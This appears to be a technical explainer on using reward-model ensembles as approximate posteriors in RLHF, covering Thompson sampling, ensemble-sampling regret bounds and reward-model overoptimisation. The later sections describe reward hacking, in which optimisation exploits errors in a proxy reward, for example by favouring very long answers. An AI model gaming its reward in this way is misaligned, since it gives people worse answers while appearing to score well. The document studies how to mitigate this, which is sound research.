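# Reward-model ensembles as an approximate posterior in RLHF, and the computational cost of the argmax

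## Reward posteriors, Thompson sampling and the argmax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores match the raters' preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers usually use a single reward model, but many scoring functions fit the same comparisons about equally well, and these functions can give very different scores to answers that no rater has seen. One response is to treat the reward function as an unknown with a probability distribution, and to apply a rule from the theory of bandits (problems of repeated choice with uncertain payoffs). The rule is to draw one reward function at random from the distribution and give the answer that it scores highest.

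### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people. These answers are expensive, and there is rarely one correct text to imitate for qualities like tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the second stage collects comparisons and fits the reward model to them. In one pair from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, and the rater prefers the second. In the third stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the language model's expected score under the reward model, with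 a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model of stage one, called the reference model, π_ref.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained transformer, remove its output layer and put a small scoring layer in its place. The transformer, or backbone, turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector (4,096 numbers long in LLaMA 7B), and the small layer, or head, turns the vector into a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

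P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model then means choosing r to make the n recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the winner of each pair and y⁻ for the loser, the loss to minimise is

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻))

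If the backbone stays frozen and the head is linear, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors.

### Why the comparisons leave the reward open

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt cannot be detected from ratings. It is also harmless, because the same response still scores highest. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity of this sort remains even with infinite data, for agents that act over many steps. They found that noisy raters can reveal more than perfect ones. Perfect raters reveal only the order of the options, but if raters make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the frequency of those mistakes also reveals the size of the gaps between scores. By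 their criterion, which also applies to language models, ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision.

Finite data, a case Skalse and colleagues leave to future work, easily fail that criterion. For example, when a linear head with 4,096 weights is trained on 3,000 comparisons, each comparison constrains the weights along only one direction, the difference between the feature vectors of its two responses. The weights can therefore move in at least 1,096 independent directions without changing the loss, although the scores of unseen responses do change. Training the whole backbone frees far more weights.

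Extra comparisons narrow down the reward function, but slowly, because the ratings are noisy. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and seven prefer y. The best-fitting reward difference in favor of y is ln(7/3), about 0.85, but the votes are still 44% as likely under a difference of zero. A training run returns only one of the many reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and its loss doesn't show how many others there are.

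### Ignorance and rater randomness

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that raters really do split evenly over the pair. It can also mean that the training data contain nothing relevant to it. The second case is epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons would reduce it; no quantity of data will make a rater's coin flip predictable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses a standard decomposition of variance to separate the two. Write Y for the label (1 if y wins, 0 otherwise) and q_r for the chance of a win under reward function r:

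Var(Y) = Var_r(q_r) + E_r(q_r (1 − q_r))

The first term is the epistemic part, which measures how much predictions vary across plausible reward functions. The second is the noise that would remain even if the true reward function were known.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the randomness is in the rater's choice and none is in the reward, so any spread over reward functions counts as ignorance. *RewardUQ* cites work that gives each reward its own Gaussian noise, which pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models both the ambiguity of human preferences, using a random representation of the response, and ignorance of the reward function, using a distribution over the final layer's weights. The Bradley-Terry assumption is least plausible when raters want different things, because no single reward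 function produced their choices.

Bayes' rule turns the crowd of candidate functions into a distribution. For comparisons D,

p(r | D) = p(r) × Π_i σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)) / p(D)

The more plausible a reward function was beforehand, and the more probable it makes the raters' choices, the higher its posterior probability. The denominator p(D) only makes the probabilities sum to one. An ordinary reward model is a single point in this posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a scalar model fitted by the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

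### Thompson sampling and regret

William Thompson proposed his rule in 1933, for allocating patients between two treatments in clinical trials. Applied to responses, it is

draw r from p(r | D), then give y = argmax over all y of r(x, y)

where the argmax is the response with the highest score. Each response therefore comes up with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. A greedy rule instead averages over the posterior and maximises the average.

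Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a three-armed slot machine. The first two arms have each been pulled a thousand times, so their success rates are known to be close to 0.6 and 0.4. The third has been pulled only a handful of times, and its expected success rate is also 0.4, but with wide uncertainty. The greedy rule plays the first arm, probably forever. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It ignores the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, and keeps trying the third, which might be better. A greedy rule that occasionally picks an arm uniformly at random would try the second arm as often as the third, although only the third is worth exploring.

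The usual yardstick for such rules is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option each time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, carry it over to language models by treating each prompt as a round in which the system submits two responses, y and y′, to a rater. With r as the true reward and y_best as its argmax, the regret of T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ_t ( r(x_t, y_best) − (r(x_t, y_t) + r(x_t, y_t′)) / 2 )

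For a simple bandit with a fixed set of arms, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that the expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than the order of √(number of arms × T × ln T), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This bound is of little use when every possible text is an arm, because the number of arms is then huge. With text, we have to hope that a comparison of two responses is informative about many others, through the reward model they share.

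### An example with four reward functions

Suppose the posterior for some prompt holds four reward functions, all equally likely, and only three responses are possible.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | Mean | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 25% |

Maximising the mean reward always picks A. Thompson sampling picks B when it draws r₁ or r₂, which is half the time, C when it draws r₃, and A when it draws r₄. The functions r₁ and r₂ agree on all three responses, so comparisons among these responses can't distinguish the two functions, but choosing the best response to this prompt doesn't require distinguishing them. A's constant score of 1 is partly a convention, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so we can add a constant to each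 function to make A's score 1.

If a user will read one answer and nobody will learn from it, the best rule is to choose the answer with the highest mean reward. This gives an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.69 for Thompson sampling. Perfect knowledge of the reward would raise the average to 1.75, but a system that always shows A never gets closer to that.

Suppose a rater compares B with A. If B wins, Bayes' rule raises r₁ and r₂ to 40% each and cuts r₃ to 6% and r₄ to 15%. B's mean rises to 1.52, so the mean rule switches to B. If A wins, A keeps the highest mean. B wins 46% of the time, so averaged over both outcomes, the expected reward of the next greedy choice rises from 1.00 to 1.24. Thompson sampling accepts a worse answer now to make gains like this possible, so it suits systems that will answer many more prompts and see the feedback. Russo and colleagues state that greedier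 rules usually do better when few rounds are left or there is little need to explore.

Paid annotation needs a different method, because showing an annotator a poor response doesn't harm any user. For this setting, Liu and colleagues draw the first response by Thompson sampling, then pair it with the response whose probability of beating it varies most across the posterior. If the first response is B, the epistemic variance of the label is 0.075 against A and 0.119 against C, so the annotator should compare B with C, even though C has the lowest mean of the three.

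### Softer ways to maximise

Picking the top of three scores is trivial. With text, practice falls back on weaker operations, and the simplest is best-of-N:

draw y_1, …, y_N from π_ref(· | x), then keep the y_i with the largest r(x, y_i)

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so it can't find the best response unless that response is among the samples. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often and B is the best response under r₁, four samples miss B about 20% of the time.

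Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and the penalty in RLHF's third stage measures how far the new model π has moved. The measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of how much more likely π makes them than π_ref does, on a log scale. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The third stage maximises the expected reward minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref). As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, this problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

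π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

It is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. To see why it is the optimum, substitute π_β into the objective, which becomes (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_β). Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π equals π_β. (Many papers use the letter β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.)

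A larger β weakens the penalty and moves the distribution closer to the argmax. Under r₁, with the same uniform reference model, B has a probability of 67% at β = 1, with a KL divergence of 0.27 nats, and 99% at β = 5. Putting all the probability on B gives a KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

### The two steps that fail

On a small enough problem, both steps of Thompson sampling, drawing a reward function from the posterior and maximising it, take little compute. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) drew 100,000 samples from the posterior over reward functions for Atari games in five minutes on a laptop, after compressing the game into a low-dimensional set of features. Liu and colleagues write out Thompson sampling for language models and call it intractable. Computing the posterior, or sampling from it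 exactly, is infeasible for nearly all reward models built on large transformers, so researchers use a finite set of models instead. Even given a reward function, nobody can maximise it over all responses, because the candidates are token sequences of any length.

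## 2017 to 2023: a finite set of models in place of the posterior

Thompson sampling only ever needs one plausible reward function at a time. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, therefore keep a set of K models, update all of them as data arrive, and draw from this set whenever Thompson sampling would draw from the posterior. They study bandits that return a numerical reward for each action. For a language model, the action would be a response and each member of the set a reward model. The algorithm has three steps:

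1. Before any data arrive, draw K models independently from the prior.
2. In each round, pick one of the K models at random, take the action that it scores highest, and observe the reward.
3. Update every model on the new reward, after adding a separate random number to that reward for each model.

The random numbers in step 3 keep the models different from one another. Each model's noise for an observation stays fixed, so an update only has to process the newest observation and takes as much computation in round 10,000 as in round 1. However, K models can select at most K different actions in a round. In the earlier example with four reward functions, four independent draws from the posterior would miss r₃ 32% of the time, and then no model would select response C.

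### Why a perturbed fit is a posterior sample

Suppose the reward is linear in d features of the action, so that R_s = a_s · θ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀. Member k starts from its own prior draw θ̃_k and receives private noise e_{s,k}, also of variance σ². After t rounds its weights are

θ_k = argmin over v of (1/σ²) Σ_s (R_s + e_{s,k} − a_s · v)² + (v − θ̃_k)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (v − θ̃_k)

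The first term fits the perturbed rewards, and the second pulls the member back towards its own prior draw. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ_k = S_t ( (1/σ²) Σ_s a_s (R_s + e_{s,k}) + S₀⁻¹ θ̃_k ), where S_t = ( (1/σ²) Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ + S₀⁻¹ )⁻¹

The matrix S_t is the posterior covariance of θ. With the actions and rewards fixed, θ_k is a linear function of the private noise and the prior draw, which are both Gaussian, so θ_k is Gaussian too. Its mean is the posterior mean, because the noise has mean zero and θ̃_k has mean μ₀. Inside the bracket, the noise contributes (1/σ²) Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ to the covariance and the prior draw contributes S₀⁻¹. These add up to S_t⁻¹, so the covariance of θ_k is S_t S_t⁻¹ S_t = S_t. Each member is therefore an exact posterior sample, independent of the others.

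For a single action with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and observed rewards of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the posterior mean is 4.5/4 = 1.125 and the posterior variance is 1/4. An ensemble member with a prior draw of −0.6 and private noise of 0.3, −1.1 and 0.4 has an estimate of (4.5 − 0.4 − 0.6)/4 = 0.875. Across members, the noise contributes a variance of 3/16 and the prior draws contribute 1/16, which add up to the posterior variance of 1/4. Before the first reward arrives, all of the spread comes from the prior draws, so without them every member would give an untried action the same score.

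The proof covers only actions fixed in advance. In ensemble sampling the members choose the actions, so the noise in one member affects which data all of them see later. If noise inflates a member's estimate of some action, that member tends to choose the action and collect data that correct the estimate. If noise deflates the estimate, the correction may not come until another member chooses the action. The members are then no longer independent posterior samples, and this dependence made the method so hard to analyse.

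### How many members the guarantees require

Lu and Van Roy offered a bound for linear bandits with M actions. It said that ensemble sampling loses at most ε more per round than Thompson sampling, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst actions, if

K ≥ (4M/ε²) ln(4MT/ε³)

The formula was attractive because the ensemble size K grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, but its constants are large. For 50 actions, 2,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, it requires about 396,000 members, while exact Thompson sampling would need 2,000 posterior draws. Small ensembles did much better in simulation than the formula suggests. On a bandit with 100 actions whose reward came from a single artificial neuron, 10 models beat the best-tuned version of a rule that mostly acts greedily and sometimes at random, and 50 models had regret orders of magnitude lower than that rule's.

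Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* that the proof fails at its last step, which compares ensemble sampling with Thompson sampling. That step takes the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the data that ensemble sampling has collected, and counts their total regret as the regret of Thompson sampling. But a real run of Thompson sampling would have collected different data. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) report in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw in a revised manuscript.

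Qin and colleagues replaced the argument with one that works for any algorithm. In their bound, any other algorithm pays an additional amount of regret that depends on the distance between its own action probabilities and those that Thompson sampling would use on the same data. For ensemble sampling this gives, up to constants and a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem,

Regret(T) ≤ √(d T H) + T √(M log(TK) / K)

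where H, the entropy of the best action under the prior, is at most ln M. The first term is the known bound for Thompson sampling. The second shrinks to the order of the first when K reaches about MT/d. That is a correct result but a weak one, because 50 actions, 10 features and 2,000 rounds would call for 10,000 members. It also bounds only the average regret over problems drawn from the prior.

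Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári obtained the first regret bound with a small ensemble, for any fixed θ and even for infinitely many actions. Their proof requires only that a constant share of the members overrate the best achievable reward in every round, whereas earlier analyses required the ensemble to resemble the posterior. Acting on an overoptimistic member either earns a good reward or produces data that correct the member. Their version also flips the sign of the chosen member's perturbation at random, and it needs K of order d log T. The regret bound was worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about d.

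Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, removed both the extra factor and the sign flips. They show that each member's accumulated noise along one direction in feature space behaves like a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) sampled at irregular times. The ensemble's choices affect only the sampling times, so the K walks remain independent, and enough of them stay above the required level. The argument must hold for every direction at once. The number of points in a sufficiently fine grid of directions grows as T raised to a power proportional to d, and the logarithm of that number gives the d log T.

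The newest result, *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026), reduces K further by redrawing all the perturbations whenever the accumulated data have at least doubled the information in some direction. A coarser grid is enough between redraws. With 100 features and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the required K falls from about 1,380 members to about 720. In a linear model, the redraw takes one Gaussian vector per member, but the equivalent for a neural network would be to refit every member on all past data with new noise.

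| Result | Order of K | Order of the regret, without log T factors | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | MT/d | √(dT) | M actions, average over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d^(5/2) √T | any bounded set of actions |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d^(3/2) √T | any bounded set of actions |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | d^(3/2) √T, or d √(T log M) | any bounded set, or M actions |
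| Thompson sampling | – | d^(3/2) √T, or d √(T log M) | any bounded set, or M actions |

K can't fall much below d in general. The 2026 paper by Janz and colleagues proves that with d/2 members or fewer, there are problems on which, with probability at least one half, ensemble sampling loses at least a quarter of a unit of reward per round forever. This is because, if the actions fill a ball, the action each member scores highest points along its weight vector, and each update adds only multiples of actions already taken to that vector. All future actions therefore stay within the K-dimensional space spanned by the initial draws.

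A linear head on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would need more than 2,048 members to escape this worst case. The guarantee in the 2026 upper bound requires K ≥ 2000 d ln(T/δ) for a failure probability of order δ, which is too large to be practical. Real responses probably vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so an ensemble of ten may still work on text, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

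### Why networks agree too much, and three remedies

K neural networks trained on the same data may disagree very little, even about inputs far from that data. For example, with a linear head on a frozen backbone, the loss on the comparisons is convex, and ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, gives it a single minimum. K heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons therefore end up with the same weights, wherever they started. Without weight decay, gradient descent never moves the weights in directions that the comparisons don't constrain, so the heads keep their random initial values in those directions and continue to disagree.

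No such clean result exists for deep networks. The ensemble members share their data, loss, architecture and optimiser, and nothing in the loss rewards disagreement. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has seen only rewards of zero. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, so the ensemble gives it no reason to explore.

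One remedy, taken from the linear proof, is to start each member from its own random weights and penalise the distance from those weights instead of from zero. Lu and Van Roy trained their neural networks this way.

Bootstrapping instead trains each member on n observations drawn with replacement from the n available, which leaves out about 37% of them and repeats others. This suits comparison data, because adding Gaussian noise makes little sense when a label only records which response won. Members then disagree where the evidence is thin or contradictory, but resampling creates no disagreement where there is no evidence. For example, every resample of a dataset containing only zeros also contains only zeros.

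Osband and colleagues proposed to add a fixed random network to each member. Member k predicts

f_k(x) + p_k(x)

where p_k is a network with random weights that never change, and training adjusts f_k so that the sum fits the data. Where data exist, f_k learns to cancel p_k. Elsewhere the prediction depends on how the two networks generalise, and p_k differs from member to member. In a linear model this is the same thing as the pull towards random initial weights: write each member's weights as the prior draw plus a correction, and the penalty on the distance from the prior draw becomes a penalty on the size of the correction.

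With neural networks, fixed prior networks worked better than a pull towards initial weights. Osband and colleagues tested both methods on a family of grids in which an agent must move right N times in a row to earn a reward of 1, with a small penalty for each move on the way. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find the reward. With K = 20 and N up to 60, only the ensemble with fixed prior networks scaled to the large grids, in time roughly proportional to N³. The pull towards initial weights brought little or no benefit over plain bootstrapping. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, only the version with prior networks ever earned a positive reward. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on millions of weights has little effect on the output, whereas an added function changes the output directly. Larger ensembles did better in the grids, but the gain levelled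 off early.

All of these are exploration problems in which performance depends mostly on the prior, so they are close to a best case for prior networks. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) examined prior functions and bootstrapping more generally in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. They found that prior functions can significantly improve an ensemble's joint predictions, meaning its predictions for several inputs at once, and that bootstrapping helps further when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. That ratio should vary in preference data, because raters split almost evenly over two similar responses and agree almost unanimously when one response is much better.

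Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble. It switches off random parts of a single network and treats the varying outputs as posterior samples. Osband and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every observation in the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The spread of the outputs is therefore the same whether a result rests on one rating or on a thousand identical ones.

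### Drawing a reward function by drawing an index

*Ensemble* suggests K separate networks, but all that Thompson sampling requires is a way to draw a function. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) defines a class of networks that take an additional input z, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Applied to rewards, the network computes

r(x, y | z), with z drawn from P_Z

Drawing z once and holding it fixed gives a complete reward function, which can score any number of responses consistently. An ensemble is the special case where z is a whole number from 1 to K. An ordinary reward model's output doesn't depend on z. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the variation in output across values of z to represent epistemic uncertainty.

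The index z matters most for joint predictions. Suppose a reward model gives even odds on each of two comparisons. If it ignores z, it gives a 25% chance that the first-listed response wins in both. If instead a win is 90% likely in both comparisons when z is positive and 10% likely in both when z is negative, each comparison still has even odds, but the chance of winning both rises to (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. In this second model, the result of one comparison helps predict the other, which makes exploration worthwhile. Two models with identical predictions for every single pair can therefore lead to very different choices of what to ask a rater.

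A common construction, the epinet, adds a small network to a large one. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) tests a version on an image classifier, where the small network receives the 768 features from the classifier's last hidden layer and ten random numbers z. The small network has two hidden layers of 256 units, and its output, which is linear in z, is added to the large network's prediction. A frozen random network again serves as the prior. Gradients from the small network don't reach the large one, so training the uncertainty estimate doesn't change the features. Drawing another function requires rerunning only the small network, and the number of functions isn't limited to K, although the epinet's form restricts what those functions can be.

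### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined reward ensembles with human comparisons before most of this theory existed. It trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's judgements about which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. The reward model was a bootstrapped ensemble. Each member trained on as many comparisons as the dataset held, drawn with replacement, and the system normalised each member's rewards before averaging them. The agent maximised that average, so it followed the greedy rule rather than Thompson sampling.

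The system used disagreement among the ensemble's members to choose which comparisons to request. It drew a large number of clip pairs from the agent's recent behaviour, had each member predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this "a crude approximation" and report that in some tasks it made performance worse. They tested the method by removing one component at a time. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper, lists a version with randomly chosen pairs, a version with a single predictor (and therefore also random pairs), and a version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The last version performed poorly, so collecting fresh comparisons during training mattered a great deal, but choosing them by disagreement did not reliably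 improve performance.

One plausible reason for this is that the members had no prior networks, so they could easily agree about behaviour that none of them had seen rated. Another is that a comparison with high variance isn't necessarily useful. The members may disagree sharply about two clips of a robot falling over in different ways, but which clip is better has no bearing on how the robot should walk. Christiano and colleagues say that the ideal criterion would be the expected value of the information in a comparison, which they left to future work. Liu and colleagues' 2024 method partly avoids the second problem, because at least one response in each pair is a candidate for the best.

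### From bandits to text

The regret bounds assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the system observes it with well-behaved noise. In RLHF, raters only pick the winner of each comparison. The closest results to this setting are for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Sun and colleagues proved a bound for these models in 2025, but according to Hwang and Oh's survey of earlier results, it covers a fixed list of M actions and needs an ensemble whose size grows with M.

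Assuming fixed features is reasonable when only the heads are trained on a frozen backbone, but poor when training also changes the backbone. Qin and colleagues point out that very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave approximately like Gaussian processes, which generalize the linear model, and that their bound extends to Gaussian processes with finitely many actions. They do not prove that it extends to real networks.

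A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000^100 possible responses of 100 tokens, but the finite-action regret bound of Hwang and Oh depends on the logarithm of this number, about 1,040. For a head with 4,096 features, this is the tighter of the two regret bounds, and the number of ensemble members it requires does not depend on M. The bound also holds when the set of actions changes from round to round, as it does when each prompt has its own possible responses.

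These proofs all assume that step 2 of the algorithm finds the exact argmax of the chosen member in every round. In a simulation with 100 actions, that takes 100 evaluations per round. Janz and colleagues discuss a variant that takes the best action over all K members, but they prefer choosing one member at random when maximisation takes a lot of computation, because this needs one maximisation per round instead of K. With a reward model over text, an exhaustive search can't complete even one maximisation.

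## 2022 to 2024: reward-model ensembles against overoptimisation

Every reward model overrates some responses, and even a partial search over text for high scores tends to find them. The bandit proofs avoid this problem because each chosen action brings new feedback that corrects the mistake. In the usual RLHF pipeline, the reward model stays fixed, so its score can keep rising when the responses have stopped improving or are getting worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble might prevent it if its members disagree about the responses that a single member overrates.

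### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need the true reward of so many responses that human ratings are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

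They measured the distance travelled from the initial model as d = √KL. For best-of-N they used KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.6 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. The gain in gold reward followed two curves, each with its own fitted constants a and b:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to N = 60,000.

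Best-of-N moves away from the reference model slowly. If its curve peaked at N = 1,000, the gain would not vanish until N reached about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning moves much further, so it can do more damage. It also uses far more KL for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much the two methods optimise.

Larger proxies were more robust, and b fell smoothly as the parameter count grew. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one didn't help, but four times as many comparisons did. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended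 on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the gold score. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but the gold score still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the responses move away from its training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that has learned this will also reward extremely long answers.

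One of their test prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model also makes mistakes, which this design treats as correct.

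### What later work confirmed and revised

Later papers have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did so with openly available models, although they found the pattern hard to see in best-of-N until they added noise to the labels. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) did so under PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

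The exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-N formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

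Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses admissible. For n comparisons, any method's gain over the reference model satisfies

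gain ≤ σ √(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pn)})

The KL limit holds because the reference model samples responses independently of their rewards, so a policy that stays close to it can't favour good responses by much. The data limit holds because the n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are admissible, and the data contain no information about any others. A method can do no better than pick the best of those 2pn, and the maximum of m Gaussian variables exceeds their mean by at most about σ √(2 ln m).

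Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (n). For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score under best-of-N fitted a straight line in √(ln n) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √n. A line in ln n did almost as well, at 0.990, and their test could not separate the two for that proxy. Either way, returns diminish severely, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln n) by only 25%. The experiments used a gold model instead of human raters and never trained a policy, so they don't show that the law holds for human raters or for PPO.

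If developers collect new labels and fit a new reward model k times during optimisation, the formula of Gao and colleagues also implies an extra gain of b d ln k, at least while k is small. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round, but that the improvement starts to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappears.

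### Three ways to score a response with K members

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning K scores into one:

mean: m(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k r_k(x, y)

worst case: min over k of r_k(x, y)

variance-penalised: m(x, y) − λ (1/K) Σ_k (r_k(x, y) − m(x, y))²

If one member wildly overrates a response, the mean still rises. The worst-case score doesn't, as long as at least one member gets the response right. The variance-penalised score falls when members disagree, and λ sets how much. For the earlier example with four equally likely reward functions, the scores are:

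| Response | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.75 | −1 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.25 | −1 | −0.34 |

All three rules select A, but its margin over B is wider under the cautious rules. If A scored 0.5 under every function, only the mean would select B.

The zero point of each reward function is arbitrary, but the cautious rules' choices depend on it. Suppose we shift each function so that B always scores 0. A's mean is still 0.25 higher than B's, but A's worst score is now −1, under r₁ and r₂, so both cautious rules choose B. If we fix C at 0 instead, the worst-case rule chooses C, which has the lowest mean of the three. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians are meaningless if each member has its own zero point. They add a small penalty to the training loss on the squared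 sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all members towards a common zero.

If the ensemble's mean were the true posterior mean, overoptimisation could not happen on average. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proof. When the proxy is the expected reward given the data, the expected true reward of any policy chosen from those data equals its expected proxy score, so raising the score also raises the true reward on average. If optimising an ensemble's mean lowers the gold score, the ensemble is therefore a poor approximation of the posterior. Its members may agree too much, or the assumed prior or rater noise may be wrong. Penalising disagreement is a workaround that can only help if the remaining disagreement still indicates where the reward estimates are wrong.

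### The case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data. The members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the head and the order of the training data. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion and the gold model had 7 billion. The main experiments flipped 25% of the gold model's labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

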